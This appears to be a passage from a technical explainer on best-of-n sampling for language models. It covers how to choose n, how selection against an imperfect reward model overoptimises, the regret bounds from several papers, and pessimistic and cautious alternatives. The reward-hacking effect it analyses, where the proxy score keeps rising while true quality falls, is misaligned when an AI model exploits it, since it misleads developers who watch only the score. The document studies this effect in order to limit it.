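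However, BLADE no longer imitates best-of-n for any particular n. Its target keeps rising as the model improves, whereas a model imitating best-of-n should stop changing once it has learned π^(n). The updates also don't depend on n, because BLADE multiplies log F by n − 1 but its training algorithm, GRPO, cancels that factor when it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. How far the policy moves then depends on the KL coefficient and the length of training, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

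Best-of-n sampling can make a completion at most n times as probable as it was under the original model, but this limit does not apply to a model trained to imitate it. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, for example, training with the gap loss moved probability to long responses that selection would not have favoured. A developer who wants a different n or a different reward must also train again.

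How well a fine-tuned model can match best-of-n also depends on the task. If the reward favours a polite tone, the model can learn to be polite on every new prompt. If the reward checks the answer to a hard maths problem, best-of-64 can succeed by making 64 attempts and selecting a correct one. The fine-tuned model gets only one attempt, and training on winning answers to other problems may not teach it how to find the solution.

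## Choosing n, the only setting, when the reward is imperfect

A developer who trains a model with reinforcement learning has to choose a KL coefficient β, a learning rate, a batch size and a stopping time. Trying every combination of five values for each would take 625 training runs. Best-of-n has only one setting, and a developer can test all nine powers of two from 1 to 256 on one stored pool of completions. Unlike β, n doesn't need to be adjusted to the scale of the reward scores.

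Counting the training settings somewhat overstates the difference, because some of them have the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the true reward at a given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the other training settings.

### Settings outside the selection rule

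Best-of-n adds only one setting, n. Someone also has to choose the temperature, the length limit, the instructions in the prompt and the reward model, but these choices define π_ref and r, which the selection rule takes as given. PPO requires the same choices.

Even if n is counted as the only setting, the best n depends on other choices the developer has to make, including the sampling temperature and the reward model. Extra draws help little at a temperature near 0, and the best n is smaller for a reward model that makes frequent errors than for an accurate one. A developer who changes any of these choices should choose n again.

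Because n is the only setting, it determines how strictly the procedure selects, how far the policy can move from the reference model and how much compute each request takes. Huang and colleagues point out that this creates a conflict, because a large n makes it more likely that a good completion is among the candidates, while a small n keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the reward model is more reliable. Even with unlimited compute, a developer can't search more widely without also selecting more strictly.

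### A rare completion that scores too high

If the reward were always right, a larger n would never lower the average true reward. The following example shows what one error can do. A reference model has three possible completions:

- a bad one, with probability 59%, score 0 and true reward 0
- a good one, with probability 40%, score 1 and true reward 1
- an overrated one, with probability 1%, score 2 and true reward 0

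The average true reward is the probability of the good completion, which is 0.99ⁿ − 0.59ⁿ.

| n | Bad | Good | Overrated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 1.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 34.8% | 63.2% | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 83.9% | 3.9% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 90.8% | 7.7% | 1.06 |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.15 |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 1.47 |
| 256 | under 0.1% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.92 |

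Up to n = 8, extra draws mostly replace bad completions with good ones. After that, almost no bad completions are left, and extra draws mostly replace good completions with the overrated one. From n = 92 onwards, best-of-n does worse than a single draw. The average score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would not notice the decline in quality.

Making the error rarer raises the best n less than one might expect. If the overrated completion had a probability of 0.1% and the bad one 59.9%, the best n would rise from 8 to 12, where the success rate would be 98.6%.

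Random noise in the scores doesn't have to cause a decline. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The average true gain is then a fixed share of the gain in score:

true gain = gain in score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, best-of-16 improves the true reward by 1.25 standard deviations instead of 1.77. Noise makes each draw less useful, but a larger n still increases the true reward. The true reward falls as n grows only if errors are especially common or large among the highest-scoring completions, as in the example.

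### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in 2022 with GPT-3 models. Their gold reward model, the stand-in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters, and they used its verdicts to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n selected on a proxy, and the gold model scored the result. The average gold reward, measured from its value at n = 1, closely followed

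gold reward = d · (a − b·d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the usual formula for the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 64, the gain disappears only at n ≈ 890,000, so a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or four would lose little.

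That reassurance applies to averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. In the example above, the peak is at n = 8 and the return to the starting level is at n = 92. For a peak at n = 8, the fitted form would put that return at about n = 335.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the reference model mattered less for the choice of n. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked in gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that a value of n tuned on one might suit the other. More recent results on school maths problems, discussed below, show that this isn't always true.

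### Regret and coverage

A fitted curve describes one set of experiments. Huang and colleagues instead ask what best-of-n can guarantee for any reference model and any reward model with a given error. Their measure is *regret*, the average true reward of a good comparison policy π* minus that of best-of-n. The guarantee depends on two quantities:

- ε_r, the root-mean-square difference between score and true reward over the reference model's outputs. In the example it is √(0.01 × 2²) = 0.2.
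- C, the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the outputs of π*. A high C means poor coverage, because the reference model rarely writes what π* would write.

If π* always returns the good completion in the example, then C = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

The main idea of the proof is to compare best-of-n with an imitation of π* built from the same draws:

1. Suppose π* makes no completion more than M times as probable as the reference model does. Von Neumann's rejection sampling can then turn reference draws into draws from π*, and the chance that it rejects all n of them is at most e^(−n/M).
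2. Best-of-n takes the highest score among the draws, so its score is at least as high as that of the imitation.
3. Moving from scores to true rewards costs at most the average error under each policy. For best-of-n, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the earlier chi-squared bound limit this error to ε_r·n/√(2n − 1), which is roughly ε_r·√(n/2).

The limit in step 3 can be close to the actual amount by which the average score exceeds the average true reward. In the example with n = 64, the limit is 1.14 and the actual amount is 0.95.

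If π* makes some completions far more probable than the reference model does, the proof first reduces their probability to M times the reference probability. The share of π* lost in this way is at most C/M. Choosing M slightly smaller than n gives, for large enough n and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε_r)/n + ε_r · √n

where scores and true rewards lie between 0 and R. The first term falls as n grows because the draws are more likely to include something as good as π* would write. The second rises because best-of-n finds more of the reward model's errors.

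Ignoring R and logarithms, the best compromise is an n proportional to (C/ε_r)^(2/3), which gives a regret proportional to C^(1/3)·ε_r^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't improve on this dependence on ε_r in general. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below √C·ε_r/4, and that a different algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of eight therefore lowers the guaranteed regret of tuned best-of-n by a factor of four, and the best possible guarantee by a factor of eight.

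Best-of-n does much better under *uniform coverage*, where the maximum of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), C_max, is moderate. Step 1 then works without reducing any probabilities, so the first term of the regret falls exponentially as n grows. With n proportional to C_max·log(R/ε_r), the regret is about √C_max·ε_r, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the example, C_max is also 2.5, so the formula gives n = 2.5 × log(2/0.2) ≈ 5.8 if we set the unknown constant to 1, compared with an actual best n of 8.

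The two measures of coverage, C and C_max, can differ greatly. Suppose a comparison policy makes some completions 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does, and these make up 0.1% of its outputs. If the rest are about as probable as under the reference model, C is only about 2, but C_max is 1,000. On pass-or-fail tasks, the two are equal if π* is the reference model restricted to correct answers, because every correct answer becomes 1/p times as probable. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal on such tasks.

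### Pessimistic selection

The better algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose separates the two jobs of n. Its target is the policy with the highest average score minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The weight of a completion in this policy is

max(0, (score − λ)/γ)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from n draws, then applies von Neumann's rejection sampling, accepting higher-scoring completions more often. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw.

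Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because the chi-squared penalty reduces how much the policy relies on high scores for rare completions, where errors are hardest to rule out. In the example, setting γ to 0.42 gives the good completion a probability of 95.2%, compared with 90.8% for the best possible n. That probability falls to 78% at γ = 0.05, and at γ = 0.01 the policy always returns the overrated completion. The developer still has to choose γ well, but for a given γ, more draws only bring the output closer to the target, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

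Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and OASST, an open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems by 5.61% relative to the reference model. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.87%, which is less than the stated uncertainty. With ArmoRM, a larger reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.12% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.44%.

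This comparison favours the pessimistic method because it used the best γ for each task but kept n at 8,192. It shows that the method protects against a badly chosen n, but not that it beats best-of-n when n is also tuned.

### Why a different goal changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-n. They argue that, when tuned, it mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method in practice, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed, and that the theory should explain this. In their own analysis, they measure success by the win rate against the reference model, judged by the true reward.

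| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High true win rate |
| Error of the reward model | Squared difference between score and true reward | Share of pairs of reference completions that it ranks wrongly |
| Coverage | Average probability ratio, C | Share of π* above M times the reference probability |
| Tuned best-of-n | Optimal rate only under uniform coverage | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

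Write ε_p for the share of wrongly ranked pairs, where a disagreement about whether two completions tie counts as half. Write E_M for the coverage measure, the total amount by which π*(y|x) exceeds M·π_ref(y|x). Up to a constant factor, they prove that

win-rate regret ≤ n · ε_p · log(1/ε_p) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε_p)

The proof follows the same outline as before. Best-of-n makes no completion more than n times as probable, so its outputs can contain at most n times as many ranking errors as the reference model's. Sriraman and Block also show that for any algorithm there are cases where the regret is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M·ε_p + E_M. With a well-chosen n, the regret of best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound.

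The two results are compatible because they count rare completions differently. Suppose one in 10,000 draws from the reference model is a brilliant completion with a true reward of 1,000. All other completions have true rewards between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives the brilliant one the lowest score. A comparison policy that returns the brilliant completion 10% of the time gains about 100 points of average reward, which best-of-n can't match. The same policy gains only about 5 percentage points of win rate, because a win by 999 points counts the same as a narrow one. The reward model's error affects at most 0.02% of pairs, but it adds 100 to the mean squared error. The cases where best-of-n performs poorly in the analysis by Huang and colleagues rely on rare, high-reward completions like this one.

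Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal when nobody observes a numerical true reward and all the evidence comes from comparisons. That is reasonable for choosing between two drafts of an email. It is less convincing when some errors are far worse than others, because a disastrous answer once in a thousand requests lowers the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. In that case, a developer should care more about average reward, measured on a scale that scores disasters far below ordinary errors.

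Neither error measure is always the stricter one. Multiplying every score by ten leaves ε_p unchanged but can make ε_r very large. Conversely, if most completions have nearly equal true rewards, small scoring errors can reverse many comparisons while ε_r stays close to zero.

### Keeping the top share instead of the winner

Overoptimisation is still possible with the changed goal, because the term n·ε_p grows with n. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n completions, keeps the top 1/M of them by score and returns one of these at random. With n = 64 and M = 4, it picks one of the 16 highest-scoring completions. As n grows, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to its top 1/M by score, which is also the policy that results from drawing until a score reaches a fixed threshold. No completion becomes more than M times as probable as it is under the reference model, however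 large n is.

In the example, the top quarter of the distribution is made up of 1 percentage point of the overrated completion and 24 of the good one. The variant with M = 4 therefore approaches a success rate of 96%. The best choice keeps the top 41% and reaches 97.6%. With M = 100, the variant keeps only the overrated completion.

Unlike the pessimistic method, this variant uses only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block prove that its win-rate regret is at most a constant times E_M + M·ε_p + 1/n, so the bound always tightens as n grows. They construct cases in which the pessimistic method, even with its best γ, has many times the win-rate regret of this variant. They report no experiments. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common when a developer doesn't need performance to keep improving with n, because M needs tuning just as n does.

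Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the candidates at random but favours high scores, can also limit the damage. Aminian and colleagues analyse its regret when the score is only a proxy for the true reward, and conclude that it helps most when the proxy is poor. They measure the proxy's error with a parameter that adjusts the measure from the mean squared error to the largest squared error on any completion. The largest error matters because soft best-of-n weights candidates exponentially by score, so one extremely high score can dominate the choice.

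In the example, soft best-of-n with unlimited draws and the best temperature returns the good completion only 72% of the time, because the overrated completion's score is far above the others. If that score were 1.1 instead of 2, the figure would be 95%. Ordinary best-of-n gives the same result in both cases. With only eight draws and a low enough temperature, soft best-of-n would come close to best-of-8's 90.8%.

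### Estimating the best n from feedback

A developer can't calculate n from these guarantees, because they contain unknown constants and depend on coverage and error, which the developer can't observe directly. The developer can instead measure the true reward at several values of n. This is easy if a program can check every stored completion, since the developer can then count how often the highest-scoring completion in a group of n is correct. Schweisthal and colleagues describe a method by Khalaf and colleagues that tunes n this way and needs the true reward of every candidate.

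Often a developer has much less information. A company might have one response per past prompt, with a rating from the user, and no ratings for other responses. Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator works with such data. For each prompt, the developer draws a pool of extra completions, scores all of them with the reward model and trains or borrows a second model to predict the true reward. The estimated value of best-of-n for that prompt is

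predicted reward of the winner + rank weight × (observed reward − predicted reward)

The first part averages the prediction for the winner over all groups of n responses in the pool. The second part uses the one rated response to correct errors in the predictions. Averaging over prompts gives an estimate for each n, and the same pool can be used for every n up to the pool's size.

Suppose the prediction model in the example also predicts that the overrated completion is good. At n = 64, almost every winner is good or overrated, so the predictions alone give an estimated success rate of 100%. The overrated completion has a rank weight of 47.4 and appears in 1% of the rated responses, each time with a prediction error of −1. The average correction is therefore −0.01 × 47.4 = −0.474, which lowers the estimate to the true value of 52.6%.

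The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, because the rank weights come from the actual selection rule. It can still be far off in a particular dataset. Among 1,000 rated responses, the overrated one would appear about ten times. If it appeared only five times, the estimate would be 76% instead of 53%.

### A rule that allows for noise

Choosing the n with the highest estimate tends to favour values whose estimates happen to be too high. Large values of n are especially risky because their estimates are the noisiest. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule:

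1. For each n above 1, estimate the improvement over a single draw, using the same prompts for both.
2. Calculate a lower confidence limit for each improvement. The limits are wide enough that all of them hold together with a probability of about 95%.
3. Choose the n with the highest lower limit. If none is above zero, use n = 1.

Step 2 sets the width of the limits by simulation. It repeatedly gives the prompts random weights and records the largest error across all values of n. Separate 95% limits for each n would be too narrow, because eight candidate values give eight chances of a misleading result. With enough data, the rule chooses a policy worse than the reference model at most about 5% of the time, and the average true reward of the policy it chooses approaches that of the best n on the list.

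Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K with three small language models and two reward models. They considered powers of two up to 256 for n and revealed one true reward for each of 3,973 prompts. The table gives the change in accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points, averaged over 100 repetitions. A choice of n counts as harmful if its accuracy is lower than that of a single draw.

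| Reward model | Reference model | Highest estimate | Harmful choices | Cautious rule | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.51 | 0% | +3.98 | 0% |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +22.91 | 0% | +20.57 | 0% |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.07 | 0% | +14.12 | 0% |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 | 0% |

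With OASST, accuracy peaked and then fell as n increased, while the average score kept rising. Best-of-256 still improved Gemma's accuracy by 4.23 points, but it lowered Llama's by 0.51 and Qwen's by 1.50. The best n for Qwen, the strongest of the three, was 1, so an n that helps one reference model can harm another under the same reward model.

With OASST, the cautious rule made far fewer harmful choices, but this saved less than one percentage point of accuracy. With Skywork, it gave up between 0.7 and 2.3 points by choosing smaller values of n than necessary. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose accuracy than to miss a gain.

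The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of n. Gemma gained about 23 points with Skywork, but no more than 5 with OASST under any selection rule. A developer with limited time should therefore compare reward models before tuning n.

The cautious rule also made harmful choices more often than its 5% target. The guarantee requires a large dataset, and at large n only a few rated responses have much weight. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate that at n = 256, the 3,973 ratings are worth only about 25 direct observations of the best-of-n policy. For Qwen with OASST, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Allowing n up to 512 raised the rate of harmful choices from 14% to 33%.

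A developer can avoid part of this problem by leaving very large values of n off the list. A developer can also drop the predictions and estimate the value from rank weights and observed rewards alone. With that estimator, the cautious rule made harmful choices at most 1% of the time, but Qwen gained only 0.38 points with Skywork. The predictions make the estimates much more precise, but they also make the intervals too narrow when n is large.

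### A different n for each prompt

A single n is a compromise between prompts that need few draws and prompts that need many. Suppose half of all prompts are like the earlier example and half are harder, with a bad completion 94% of the time, a good one 5% and an overrated one 1%. The best n is 8 for the first kind and 35 for the second, and using both values gives an average success rate of 74.8%. The best single n for all prompts is 22, which gives a success rate of only 67.3% even though it uses slightly more draws on average.

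Schweisthal and colleagues cite a method by Raman and colleagues that divides a fixed number of draws among prompts. They suggest that their own estimates for individual prompts could help learn a suitable n for each. Each estimate rests on a single rating and is far too noisy to use alone, so a model would have to learn from many similar prompts.

Scores alone aren't enough to decide how many draws to give a prompt. The method of Li, Qian and Mou mentioned earlier gives more draws to prompts whose scores vary more, which makes sense if the scores are correct. But an overrated completion also increases this variation, so the method could give the most draws to the prompts where extra selection does the most harm.
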